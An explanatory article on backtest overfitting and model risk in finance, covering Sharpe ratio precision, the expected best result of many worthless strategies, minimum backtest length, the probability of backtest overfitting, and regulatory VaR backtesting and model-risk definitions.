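# Backtest overfitting and model risk in machine-learning finance

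## What is a backtest, and how can it mislead?

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. An analyst writes the strategy as a set of rules, applies them to historical prices, and computes the profits and losses they would have produced. Investment firms rely on backtests because trading every idea for several years with real money would be slow and expensive. Greater computing power now lets a manager search through thousands or even millions of variants of a strategy before choosing one.

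A strategy with an excellent backtest can still lose money. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, proved that a researcher needs to try only a fairly small number of variants to find one with high simulated performance and no real merit. They used the term backtest overfitting for selecting a strategy because it fits the noise in the past sample, so that its advantage does not carry over to new data. Banks face a related problem, which they call model risk, when they calibrate statistical models on one period of market history and use them to forecast losses in another.

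### From an idea to an allocation

The crossing moving averages strategy trades a single stock using two averages of its price, computed each day over the last m days and the last n days, where m is smaller than n. It holds the stock whenever the m-day average is above the n-day average, and otherwise holds cash. Bailey and colleagues use this rule as their opening example of a popular strategy that is easy to overfit.

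The rule is based on the idea that prices trend. With m = 2 and n = 4, for example, the short average minus the long average equals a quarter of the latest daily price change, plus half of the change before it, plus a quarter of the change before that. No weight is negative, whatever the values of m and n, so the rule buys after rises and sells after falls. Broadly, its timing is profitable when rises tend to follow rises, which statisticians call positive autocorrelation. Researchers have long disputed whether markets have enough of it. According to *Return Decomposition of Hybrid Strategies in the Brazilian Market* (2026), Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron reported in 1992 that technical rules of this kind had predictive power, and later studies attributed part of the effect to data snooping (using the same data both to choose a rule and to judge it) and to changes in the market.

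The idea does not determine m and n. If both can be any whole number of days up to 200, there are 19,900 possible pairs, and adding a choice of ten levels at which to cut losses would raise the count to 199,000. Each configuration the analyst runs on the data is a trial, whether or not the analyst reports it.

The backtest steps through history one day at a time, applies the rule, and records the gain or loss. It should also subtract the cost of every trade. *Profitability of simple technical trading rules of Chinese stock exchange indexes* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) tested moving-average rules and a second family of rules on the Shanghai and Shenzhen indexes from the early 1990s to 2013. The best rule beat holding the index even after a correction for the number of rules tried, but transaction costs wiped out the profit. Leaving out costs is an accounting mistake that a better simulation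 can fix, but most of the literature deals with failures that are harder to see.

Data the analyst uses to design or select the strategy are in-sample, and data kept out of that process are out-of-sample. If the analyst picks m and n on prices from 2005 to 2014 and then runs the chosen pair once on 2015 to 2019, the second result is out-of-sample. If the analyst dislikes that result, changes n and tests again on 2015 to 2019, those years become in-sample too, because they influenced the choice of n.

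According to Bailey and colleagues, investors typically compare summary statistics from several backtests and allocate capital to the best performer. The usual statistic is the Sharpe ratio.

### How precise is a Sharpe ratio?

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. For q returns a year with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its annualised value is

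SR = (μ / σ) × √q

A strategy that earns 8% a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) points out that the Sharpe ratio is, apart from scaling, the t-statistic researchers use to judge whether an average differs from zero.

Nobody observes the true μ and σ, only estimates from a limited record. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how far the estimated ratio can stray from the true one. In the simplest case, with independent and normally distributed returns, the estimate from y years of data has a variance of approximately

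(1 + SR² / 2q) / y

When the true ratio is near zero, the bracket is close to 1 and the standard error is about 1/√y, which is 1.0 after one year and 0.45 after five.

A standard error of 0.45 is large compared with the Sharpe ratios that investors care about. If a strategy's true ratio is zero, its five-year record will show a ratio between −0.88 and +0.88 about 95% of the time, and 0.5 or better about 13% of the time. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen years of data before that value is two standard errors above zero, but *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* gives the common length of a backtest as one to ten years.

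Switching from monthly to daily data hardly improves the estimate of the Sharpe ratio. The number of returns per year, q, enters the formula only through the small term SR²/2q, so for a true Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years, the standard error is 0.456 with monthly data and 0.448 with daily data. Daily data does give a better estimate of volatility, but the average return depends only on the account's starting and ending values, so extra readings in between don't improve its estimate.

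The 1/√y rule is a rough guide. Lo warned against routinely annualising a monthly ratio by multiplying it by √12, which is safe when returns are independent from month to month but often wrong otherwise. Real returns also have more extreme days than the normal distribution allows, and turbulent days cluster together. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derived a version of the sampling error that accounts for both. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, judge that most published ratios are reported without such care, and they list ignoring sample length and ignoring multiple testing among five common errors.

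This imprecision in the Sharpe ratio can lead investors to plan for losses that are too small. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) compares the losses expected under a simple normal model with those that follow when the Sharpe ratio has a realistic standard error. The 90th percentile of simulated maximum losses rises to 1.48 times the benchmark, a larger effect than any difference between trading styles in the study. An investor who treats the estimated ratio as exact will therefore sometimes mistake an ordinary loss for an abnormal one.

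Banks and large funds measure potential loss in two ways. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that should be exceeded only with a stated small probability p. If a position has a one-day 99% VaR of $35,000, it should lose more than that on one day in a hundred. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on those bad days, perhaps $50,000. In symbols, let R be the return and Q the level for which Pr[R ≤ Q] = p. VaR is −Q, and ES is the average of R over the cases where R ≤ Q, with the sign reversed. ES is attractive because it reflects how large the losses are on the bad days, whereas VaR gives only the threshold where they begin.

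### Selection, leakage and a changed market

Suppose the analyst settles on m = 10 and n = 50, reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over five years, and the strategy then loses money. The loss could be bad luck, given the standard errors above. If the backtest was misleading, the three main explanations are that the analyst picked a pair that did well only by chance, information leaked into the test, or the market changed.

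Picking the best of many backtests can mislead even if each simulation is free of errors. Each performance estimate contains some luck, and the winning configuration is likely to have had a lot of it. With ten worthless configurations and one year of data, the best one should show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57. Ordinary significance tests offer little protection if nobody counts the attempts. Bailey and colleagues give the example of a test with a 5% false-positive rate. After twenty trials, a researcher can expect one specification to pass by chance and can then present only that one.

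Fitting a single model has a similar effect. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) finds that the share of the in-sample Sharpe ratio that remains out of sample falls considerably as the model uses more predictive signals, and rises as the backtest gets longer.

The remedy for selection is to record every trial and require a stronger result as the number of trials grows. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had recorded 545 trials by the time it evaluated its preregistered strategies on 139 days of test data. By the calculation for one of those strategies, the luckiest of 545 trials with no skill would reach a Sharpe ratio of about 0.26 per day, or roughly 4 per year. None of the portfolios came near that. The correction depends on a complete record of trials, but Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts rarely report how many configurations they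 tried.

Leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that was not available when the decision would have been made. *Detailed study of a moving average trading rule* (2019) contains a clear, openly labelled example. Part of the analysis transforms the price history so that its statistical properties stay roughly constant over time. No trader could have applied this transformation along the way, because it requires the whole history. For instance, if an analyst subtracts the average growth of 1970 to 2020 from every price, a simulated trade in 1990 depends on data from the following thirty years. The second part of the study avoids this problem by using only data up to time t − 1 for the decision at time t.

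That second part also shows how loosely people use the term "out-of-sample". In the study, it means only that each decision uses only past data. The study doesn't test the result on a separate period that played no part in choosing the parameters. A test of this kind can be free of leakage and still be very vulnerable to selection bias.

Holding back such a period helps, but Bailey and colleagues point out that the method ignores how many trials came before, and that outsiders have trouble believing a researcher who had the full data never looked at the held-back part. They single out Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the following six months of data, which did not yet exist. This guards against selection and leakage about as well as any test could, but six months is a very short record, and the standard error of an annual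 Sharpe ratio estimated from it is 1.4.

A backtest with neither of these faults can still mislead if the market changes. A regime is a period in which the mean, volatility and correlations of returns are roughly stable. The moving-average study divides its history into regimes that last about two years on average, and reports that autocorrelation was mostly negative after 1975. This hurts the crossing rule, which buys after rises, because rises now tended to precede falls. A backtest run in 1975 with one trial, clean data and only the information available at the time of each trade would have described the past market correctly, but it would have been a poor guide to the years that followed.

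Adjusting for the number of trials doesn't fix that problem, and neither does stricter timing. The analyst can test the rule separately on different regimes, keep the position small enough to survive a bad one, and monitor performance after trading begins, though monitoring can be slow to detect a decline. If the true Sharpe ratio drops from 1 to 0, the gap takes about four years to reach two standard errors, which is twice the average length of the regimes in that study. Changes in volatility show up much sooner, so it is better to track volatility as well as profits.

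The causes also overlap. Later researchers blamed the fading of the 1992 results on both data snooping and regime changes, and a disappointing record alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

### Two meanings of "backtest"

Bank regulators use the same word for a different check. In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for banks, backtesting means comparing a bank's daily profits and losses with the value at risk (VaR) that its model produced. This tests the model's forecast of risk, not the profitability of the position. Here, "VaR backtest" refers to the regulators' check and "backtest" alone to the simulation of a strategy.

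The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* describes the procedure. The bank counts exceptions, the days among the last 250 trading days when its loss exceeded its one-day 99% VaR. It counts once using actual results and once using the results that the previous evening's positions would have produced if left unchanged, and the higher count applies. An accurate model should yield two or three exceptions a year. Up to four put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone, and ten or more in a red zone. A multiplier in the capital calculation rises with the count, from 1.50 in the green zone to 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model.

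A year of data is a small sample here too. If exceptions are independent from day to day, an accurate model will leave the green zone in about 11% of years. If a model's VaR is so low that losses exceed it on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model will still stay in the green zone in about 44% of years.

The two checks can give opposite results for the same position. The crossing rule might lose money month after month and still pass its VaR backtest, because its losses were never larger than forecast. It might also have a high Sharpe ratio but fail the VaR backtest.

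Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) argue in *Model Risk of Risk Models* that VaR backtesting is a poor substitute for properly analysing model risk. A VaR backtest counts how often losses exceed the forecast, but the size of those losses, or whether they cluster, may matter more to the bank. Crises are also rare, so a backtest has few observations of the most important days.

### Two definitions of model risk

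The best-known definition of model risk comes from US supervisors. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined it as the harm that may follow when a bank bases decisions on model results that are "incorrect or misused". A model can contain fundamental errors, or people can apply a good model to a purpose it does not suit. In April 2026 the agencies replaced that text. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* refers to adverse financial consequences that may result from decisions based on model output, and still states that even a fundamentally sound model can carry high model risk if someone misapplies it.

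The new guidance is not binding, and it covers AI models other than generative and agentic AI. It does not count simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them as models. A bare moving-average rule could well fall outside the guidance, even though it covers the value-at-risk model for the same position. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, announced a plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

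Danielsson and colleagues define model risk more narrowly, as the potential for different models to give inconsistent answers. They measure it with the risk ratio, which is the highest risk forecast divided by the lowest across accepted models for the same asset on the same day. Nobody can observe a stock's true risk on a given day, so nobody can measure a model's error directly, but anyone can compare the forecasts of different models. If models that have all passed the bank's and the regulator's checks still differ by a factor of three, at least some of them are badly wrong.

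The converse does not hold. Several models estimated on the same quiet decade may all produce the same low estimate of risk. Model risk is then low in Danielsson and colleagues' sense but possibly high in the supervisors' sense. The 2011 guidance warned that loss estimates can become too optimistic in benign periods, when the data may not reflect stressed conditions. Danielsson and colleagues similarly acknowledge of their own measure that agreement among models in calm times may inspire false confidence in the forecasts.

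## How many trials does it take to find a good backtest in noise?

Bailey and colleagues derived the Sharpe ratio of 1.57 for the best of ten worthless configurations by combining the sampling error of a single Sharpe ratio with a standard result about the largest of several random numbers.

### The expected best of N worthless strategies

Suppose an analyst tests N strategies, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, on one year of data. By Lo's formula, each estimated ratio is roughly normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume for now that the estimates are independent.

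Write Z⁻¹(p) for the level that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p. Let a = Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N). Each draw exceeds a with probability 1/N, so on average one of the N draws does. Let b be the distance from a up to Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)), where e is about 2.718. Above that second level, the expected number of draws is only 1/e. In the far tail of the normal distribution, every further step of length b reduces the expected number by roughly the same factor, so about e^(−x) draws lie above a + bx. The probability that none do is then about exp(−e^(−x)). This is the Gumbel distribution, and its mean is the Euler–Mascheroni constant γ, about 0.577. The expected maximum is therefore about a + γb, which is the same as

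E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

For N = 10, a is 1.28 and the second level is 1.79, so b is 0.51. The approximate expected maximum is therefore 1.28 + 0.577 × 0.51 = 1.57, compared with an exact value of 1.54. The approximation gets better as N grows.

The expected maximum also has an upper bound of √(2 ln N). For any positive t, e^(t × max) is at most the sum of e^(t × draw) over all N draws, and each term averages e^(t²/2). Taking averages and then logarithms gives E[max] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. Setting t = √(2 ln N) minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound. The argument doesn't use independence, so the bound also holds for correlated trials.

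The expected best Sharpe ratio rises by 1.57 when the number of trials goes from one to ten, by 0.96 from ten to a hundred, and by 0.72 from a hundred to a thousand. The first few trials therefore inflate it the most, so even an analyst who tried only ten versions of a strategy can't ignore the problem.

### The minimum backtest length

More data shrinks the luck in every trial. Over y years, the standard deviation of each estimate is 1/√y, so the expected best ratio is E[max]/√y. Bailey and colleagues set this equal to a chosen Sharpe ratio S and solved for y. They call the result the minimum backtest length:

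y ≈ (E[max] / S)² < 2 ln N / S²

With 45 independent trials, E[max] is 2.24, and its square is 5.0. The analyst therefore needs five years of data to keep the expected highest Sharpe ratio among 45 worthless strategies at or below 1. Keeping it at or below 0.5, which is closer to what many real strategies achieve, would require 20 years.

| Independent trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years | Minimum length for S = 1 (years) | Upper bound on that length (years) |
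|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 128 | 2.62 | 1.17 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 | 13.8 |

Bailey and colleagues overstate what happens at the limit. They write that anyone who exceeds 45 trials on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to produce a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and no real merit. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, soften this to "likely". But the formula gives the average maximum, which is higher than the median because the distribution of the maximum has a long upper tail. A worthless strategy has about a 1.3% chance of reaching 1 over five years, so the chance that at least one of 45 does is 1 − 0.987⁴⁵, or about 44%. It takes about 55 trials to make this more likely than not, and about 235 to make it 95% likely.

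The same calculation shows that staying within the limit isn't safe either. With five years of data, an analyst can run at most four independent trials if the chance of a spurious Sharpe ratio of 1 is to stay below 5%. This supports Bailey and colleagues' warning that their minimum backtest length is necessary but not sufficient.

### Seven switches

Analysts can accumulate trials without noticing. Suppose the moving-average rule has a few optional conditions, such as trading only when volume is high, skipping the days before holidays, or allowing bets on falling prices. Each condition doubles the number of versions of the rule, so five give 32 and seven give 128. If the 128 versions behave like independent sequences of random trades, the best of them should show a Sharpe ratio above 2.6 on one year of data and about 1.17 on five years.

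Bailey and colleagues use this example to separate overfitting from complexity. A strategy with a hundred switches has too many versions for any computer to test them all, so nobody can find the one that fits the past perfectly. But a small search through a simple family of rules is enough to produce an impressive result. They suspect that many published backtests arose this way, although the theorem can't establish how many.

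### Correlated trials

Real trials are rarely independent. A rule that compares the 10-day average with the 50-day average holds the stock on nearly the same days as a rule that compares it with the 51-day average. The 19,900 possible pairs of averages would require about 16 years of data if they were independent, but many of them are nearly identical.

Correlation between trials lowers the expected maximum Sharpe ratio. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) cites Slepian's lemma, a theorem that the largest of a set of normal variables tends to fall when their correlations rise and their means and variances stay fixed. Counting every trial as independent is therefore cautious, and can be very cautious. When Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 overlapping seasonal rules on about four years of random prices, the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, whereas the best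 of 8,800 independent trials would average about 1.9.

To be less cautious, an analyst has to estimate how much the correlation helps. The easiest case to work out is one where every pair of trials has the same correlation ρ, which *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* suggests may be a more accurate model of many strategy searches than independence. Each result is then the sum of a shared part and an individual part:

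result of trial k = √ρ × F + √(1 − ρ) × εₖ

F and all the εₖ are independent standard normal draws. F adds the same amount to every trial, so it doesn't affect which one has the highest ratio, and it averages zero. The expected maximum is therefore √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent trials. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows more generally how to obtain the moments for any ρ from those for ρ = 0. For 100 trials with a correlation of 0.5, the expected best ratio over one year is 0.71 × 2.53, or about 1.8.

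A popular shortcut is to replace the number of trials with a smaller "effective" number. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) defines this number, the effective multiplicity, as K² divided by the sum of the squared entries of the trials' correlation matrix, where K is the number of trials. If the trials are uncorrelated, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so the sum is K and the effective number is K. If the trials are identical, every entry is 1, so the sum is K² and the effective number is 1.

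In the example with 100 trials, the diagonal contributes 100 and the other 9,900 entries contribute 0.25 each, for a total of 2,575. The effective number is 10,000/2,575, or about 3.9. But four independent trials have an expected maximum of only about 1.0, compared with the correct value of 1.8, which would take about 16 independent trials to reach. An analyst who relied on the shortcut would think one year of data was enough to keep the expected best ratio to 1, when a little over three years are needed.

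The gap widens as the search grows. With ρ = 0.5, the effective number never exceeds 4, because it approaches 1/ρ² as trials are added. The true expected maximum keeps growing and is about 2.7 at 10,000 trials. The shortcut fails because the shared part F dominates the correlation matrix, while selection depends on the differences between trials, which may be small but are numerous.

Nikolopoulos's own simulations show the same failure. With 500 worthless strategies in one group and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number was 2.8, which implied an expected maximum of 1.34, but the simulated average was 2.56. These figures use absolute values, as if the researcher could reverse a losing strategy, so they are higher than the one-sided figures above. The shortcut was much more accurate when the strategies formed many separate groups of near-copies. With 100 such groups, it predicted 2.81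 and the simulation gave 2.78. Nikolopoulos therefore doesn't claim that effective multiplicity determines the maximum for every correlation matrix.

Bailey and colleagues suggest a different method, principal component analysis, which finds the main independent directions in which the trials vary. The count depends on an arbitrary cutoff for how much of the variance the components must explain. In the example with 100 trials, the first component explains 50.5% of the variance and each of the others explains 0.5%, so a cutoff of 50% gives a count of one trial and a cutoff of 90% gives 80. It is safer to skip the count and simulate noise with the measured correlations many times, recording the best result each time.

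Tuning a machine-learning model commonly produces highly correlated trials. Nikolopoulos tested 400 settings of XGBoost, a program that builds forecasts from many small decision trees, on returns that were pure noise. The effective number of trials was only 2.9. Even so, the best setting had an average in-sample t-statistic of 2.56 and passed the usual 1.96 threshold in 88% of the simulations. On later data the average fell to 0.79, about the value expected from a single worthless strategy when the sign is ignored.

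Part of the inflation can come from turning forecasts into trades. Nikolopoulos simulated 1,000 forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 between them and let each strategy trade only when its forecast crossed a threshold. Two nearly identical forecasts can cross it on different days, which makes the trades less alike than the forecasts. Under the strictest fixed threshold, the effective number rose from 1.24 to 3.34 and the average best t-statistic rose from 1.82 to 2.63. An analyst should therefore measure the correlation between the strategies' returns rather than between their forecasts.

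### Does overfitting make future results negative?

If all the strategies are worthless and past returns don't affect future ones, the strategy with the best backtest should earn nothing on average afterwards. In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues ran 400 searches for trading rules on random prices. The winning rules' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 in-sample and zero out-of-sample.

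If some strategies have real merit, the one with the best backtest should keep part of its advantage. Suppose that 100 strategies have true Sharpe ratios scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a four-year backtest adds noise of the same size. The best backtest should then have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.8, of which about 0.9 should be real. Subtracting the expected maximum of pure noise would leave only 0.5, which is too low. In simulations of this kind, *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* found that James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls each result towards the average of all trials, generally gave more accurate estimates than the subtraction.

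Bailey and colleagues go further, stating in the abstract of their 2014 paper that overfitting leads to negative expected returns out-of-sample under "memory effects". They attribute this to compensation effects, in which later results offset earlier ones, and name crowded trades, economic cycles and bursting bubbles among the causes. Their evidence comes from two simulations.

One simulation generated random walks to represent the cumulative profits of different strategies, then re-centred each path by subtracting its average step from every step. Each path then ended where it began, so a path that gained 10 in the first half had to lose 10 in the second. Choosing the path with the best first half therefore meant choosing the one with the worst second half, and the simulation showed a strong negative relationship between performance in the two halves.

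Their Proposition 6.1 proves that this must happen. If two paths have the same overall average and the same volatility in both halves, the one with the higher Sharpe ratio in-sample must have the lower one out-of-sample. The proof is correct, but re-centring requires knowledge of the whole path, including the half that hasn't happened yet, and nothing in a real market forces a strategy's profits to return to zero on the last day of the test. The losses in this simulation come from the constraint the researchers imposed, so they aren't evidence that real strategies behave this way.

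The other simulation uses an autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the one before. If m is cumulative profit, μ its long-run level and ε a random shock, then

m(today) = (1 − φ) μ + φ × m(yesterday) + σε

With φ = 0.995, any distance from the long-run level shrinks by half in about 138 steps on average. A strategy that has done well is above its long-run level, so it should fall back, losing about 92% of its gain over the 500 steps in the second half of the simulation.

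The process applies to the cumulative profit, not to the return in each period, so such a strategy has no long-run growth. It also can't produce the "persistent losses" that *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* attributes to it, because the expected losses shrink as the profit approaches its long-run level and never total more than the earlier gain.

According to Proposition 6.3, strategy A has a higher Sharpe ratio than B in-sample under this process if and only if it has a lower one out-of-sample. This is false for individual paths, because new random shocks arrive in the second half and A may be lucky again. For two independent paths that start at the long-run level, with the simulation's settings and equal volatility, the ranking reverses in about 74% of cases. If the process had no memory, it would reverse in half of them.

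The proof in the appendix shows only that the path with the higher profit at the end of the first half has the lower expected gain in the second. Even this weaker result requires both paths to start from the same level. For example, suppose the long-run level is zero, A climbs from −12 to −2, and B climbs from 0 to 5. A has earned more, but it is still below the long-run level and should keep rising, while B should fall.

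Bailey and colleagues assert that the performance of most hedge fund strategies has this kind of memory, or serial correlation, but they don't test the claim. The direction of the correlation also matters. Funds that hold assets with stale prices, for instance, tend to report smooth returns in which good months follow good months. That pattern would help a recent winner, at least for a while.

A test would also have to use long horizons. In the autoregressive simulation, the correlation between one step's profit and the next is about −0.0025, which is too small to detect in 1,000 observations. The correlation between one half-year's profit and the next is about −0.46, which would be about two standard errors from zero with ten years of data. Pooling many strategies would help, provided the same events don't drive all their returns.

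Losses after selection wouldn't prove that profits revert to a long-run level, because trading costs or a change of regime could also cause them. Stronger evidence would come from the strategies with the worst backtests. If profits do revert, these strategies should go on to make money before costs, which higher costs can't explain. Investors could then profit by buying the worst strategies or betting against the best ones, and their trades would tend to weaken the pattern. Strong and lasting compensation effects are therefore most plausible where betting against a strategy is expensive or difficult.

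## How can one estimate whether a selected backtest is overfit?

An analyst can use the expected maximum to estimate how good a result a search is likely to produce by luck, but not to determine whether a particular winner was lucky. An analyst who has kept the returns of every trial can use the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) to check whether strategies that rank high in one part of the history also rank high in the rest. The analyst can also use the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), White's Reality Check or Hansen's test of superior predictive ability to compare the winner with the best result that a set of worthless strategies would produce.

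### Splitting the history in every possible way

A single held-out period gives one answer, and a different period might have given another. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, proposed using many splits of the same history instead. They define PBO as the probability that the strategy ranked best in-sample falls below the median of all trials out-of-sample. Their estimation procedure, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV), needs only the returns of the trials and not the rules behind them:

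1. Arrange the returns in a matrix with one row for each of T periods and one column for each of N trials.
2. Cut the rows into S blocks of equal length, where S is even.
3. Take half of the blocks as in-sample data and the other half as out-of-sample data. Do this for every possible choice of blocks.
4. In each split, find the trial with the highest in-sample Sharpe ratio and rank it among all N trials out-of-sample, from 1 for the worst to N for the best.
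5. Divide that rank by N + 1 to get ω, and compute the logit λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)). The logit is zero if the winner lands exactly in the middle and negative if it lands lower.
6. The PBO is the share of splits in which the logit is zero or less.

Suppose an analyst tested three strategies over four blocks and all three were equally volatile throughout, so ranking them by total profit or by Sharpe ratio gives the same order.

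| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Z | −2 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

There are six splits. With A and B in-sample, X wins with a profit of 7, then comes last in C and D with a loss of 6. Last place is rank 1, so ω is 1/4 and the logit is −1.1. With C and D in-sample, Z wins and then comes last in A and B. In the other four splits, Y wins and stays first, for a logit of +1.1. Two of the six logits are negative, so the PBO is 33%.

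This number describes the selection procedure, not the strategy it selects. The analyst would pick Y on the full record, but both failures involve other strategies. CSCV makes each choice with only half of the data, so its PBO tends to overstate the probability of overfitting for a choice made with all of it. Bailey and colleagues recommend running CSCV on a history twice as long as the one the investor would use to choose a strategy.

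They consider S = 16 reasonable in most cases. With four years of daily data, each block covers a quarter, which is long enough to preserve most short-term patterns in the returns. Sixteen blocks allow 12,870 splits (misprinted as 12,780 in the manuscript).

Bailey and colleagues calculate that with this many logits, the standard error of the estimate is below 0.0045. This calculation assumes that the splits are independent, but they all rearrange the same historical data. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) similarly criticizes the method's designers for overlooking the high correlation between the out-of-sample sets.

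The case of two trials shows how large the real error can be. Let D be the total profit of one trial minus that of the other. Each split puts part of this difference, H, in-sample and the rest, D − H, out-of-sample. The in-sample winner loses out-of-sample if H and D − H have opposite signs, which happens when H is further than |D|/2 from its average of D/2. Across the splits, the standard deviation of H is about half the standard error of D. The PBO, which here is the share of splits in which the in-sample winner loses out-of-sample, is therefore roughly the two-sided p-value for the difference between the trials. If the trials are equally good, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the PBO. The PBO's standard deviation across histories is then about 0.29, however many splits the analyst uses.

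### A relative measure

PBO compares the winner only with the other trials. If 100 strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5, the winner's out-of-sample rank is random and the PBO averages about 50%, although any of the strategies would be worth holding. Conversely, the PBO may be near zero when the winner is the least bad of 100 losing strategies. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a high PBO can occur among skilful strategies, and they therefore also compute the probability of loss, which is the share of splits in which the winner has a negative Sharpe ratio out of sample.

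An analyst can also lower the PBO by adding bad trials. A set of 100 worthless strategies has an average PBO of about 50%. Adding 101 strategies that lose heavily in every block would reduce it to zero, because the winner would always beat more than half of the strategies. Bailey and colleagues tell researchers to leave out obviously flawed configurations, but the calculation cannot detect them.

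Bailey and colleagues also use this procedure to plot the winner's in-sample Sharpe ratio against its out-of-sample ratio for each split. They expect the slope to be negative in most practical cases and attribute this to the compensation effects from their earlier paper. But the splits would tend to produce a negative slope even if past returns had no effect on later ones. Strategy X made a total profit of 1, so any split that gives it 7 in-sample must give it −6 out-of-sample. Whenever the same strategy wins several splits, a higher profit in one half means a lower profit in the other. A negative slope therefore isn't evidence that good past returns make future returns worse.

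### Tests with a known answer

Bailey and colleagues tested CSCV on artificial returns. They generated 100 trials of 1,000 days each and adjusted 99 of them to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole sample. They gave the last trial a ratio of 0, 1 or 2.

| Sharpe ratio of the last trial | PBO, 100 trials, 1,000 days | PBO, 200 trials, 1,000 days | PBO, 100 trials, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
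| 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| 1 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0–0.04 |

The pattern makes sense, because more trials make it harder to find the one good strategy and more data makes it easier. But the level of the estimates is misleading, as the top row shows. If 100 strategies are pure noise, the in-sample winner has no advantage or disadvantage out of sample, so it should fall below the median about half the time, for a PBO of about 0.5.

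The simulation gives nearly 1 because Bailey and colleagues re-centred each series to an average of zero, as in one of their earlier simulations. Re-centring forces the best strategy in-sample to be one of the worst out-of-sample. CRAN's *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, the tutorial for a free package that runs CSCV in the programming language R, also re-centres the 100 noise series in its example. It reports a PBO of exactly 1, which it describes as expected because all the trials perform equally well. A user who learns from this example might think a PBO of 0.5 is fairly good, when it means that picking the winner was no better than picking at random.

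Re-centring also affects the row with a Sharpe ratio of 1. Without re-centring, if the last trial has a true ratio of 1 and the others have true ratios of zero, the good strategy has about a 15% chance of beating the other 99 over 500 days. Otherwise, the selected strategy has a true ratio of zero and falls below the median out of sample half the time. This gives a PBO of about 0.44, well below the reported 0.7 to 0.8. For a true ratio of 2, the same calculation gives 0.20, at the top of the reported range.

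Bailey and colleagues also checked CSCV against a separate calculation based on the distribution of the largest Sharpe ratio. Across many combinations of trial count, sample length and Sharpe ratio, the mean absolute error was 2.1 percentage points, and the largest was 9.9 points, where CSCV estimated 24.7% instead of 14.8%. But the benchmark calculation assumes the same re-centring, so the agreement doesn't show how well PBO predicts results on new data. A better argument for CSCV is that if returns are independent over time and their distribution doesn't change, the two halves of each split are independent samples from the same distribution, so the estimate is right on average for a choice based on half the data.

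### A seasonal rule on random prices

Bailey and colleagues also applied CSCV to their search of 8,800 seasonal rules. The search resembles what a real analyst might do to test a belief that a market tends to rise or fall at a certain time of the month. The rules cover every combination of four parameters: the business day on which to enter (22 options), the number of days to hold (20), the loss that triggers an early exit (10), and whether to bet on a rise or a fall (2).

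The four years of prices followed a random walk, so none of the 8,800 versions of the trading rule could have real merit. The best one bought on the 11th business day of each month and held for four days, selling early if the loss reached one standard deviation. Its annualised Sharpe ratio was 1.27. The chance of a worthless rule doing at least this well is less than 1%, according to a test that ignores the other 8,799 versions.

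CSCV gave a PBO of 55%. In every split, the selected strategy had a positive in-sample Sharpe ratio, between 1 and 2.2, but its out-of-sample ratio was negative in 53% of splits. Both percentages are close to one half, as expected for noise when the strategies were not individually re-centred.

For comparison, they generated a second random series and added a real effect by raising the average return on the first five days of each month by a quarter of a daily standard deviation. The search selected a rule of buying on the first day and holding for four days, which had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54. This time the PBO was 13%, and 13% of the out-of-sample Sharpe ratios were negative.

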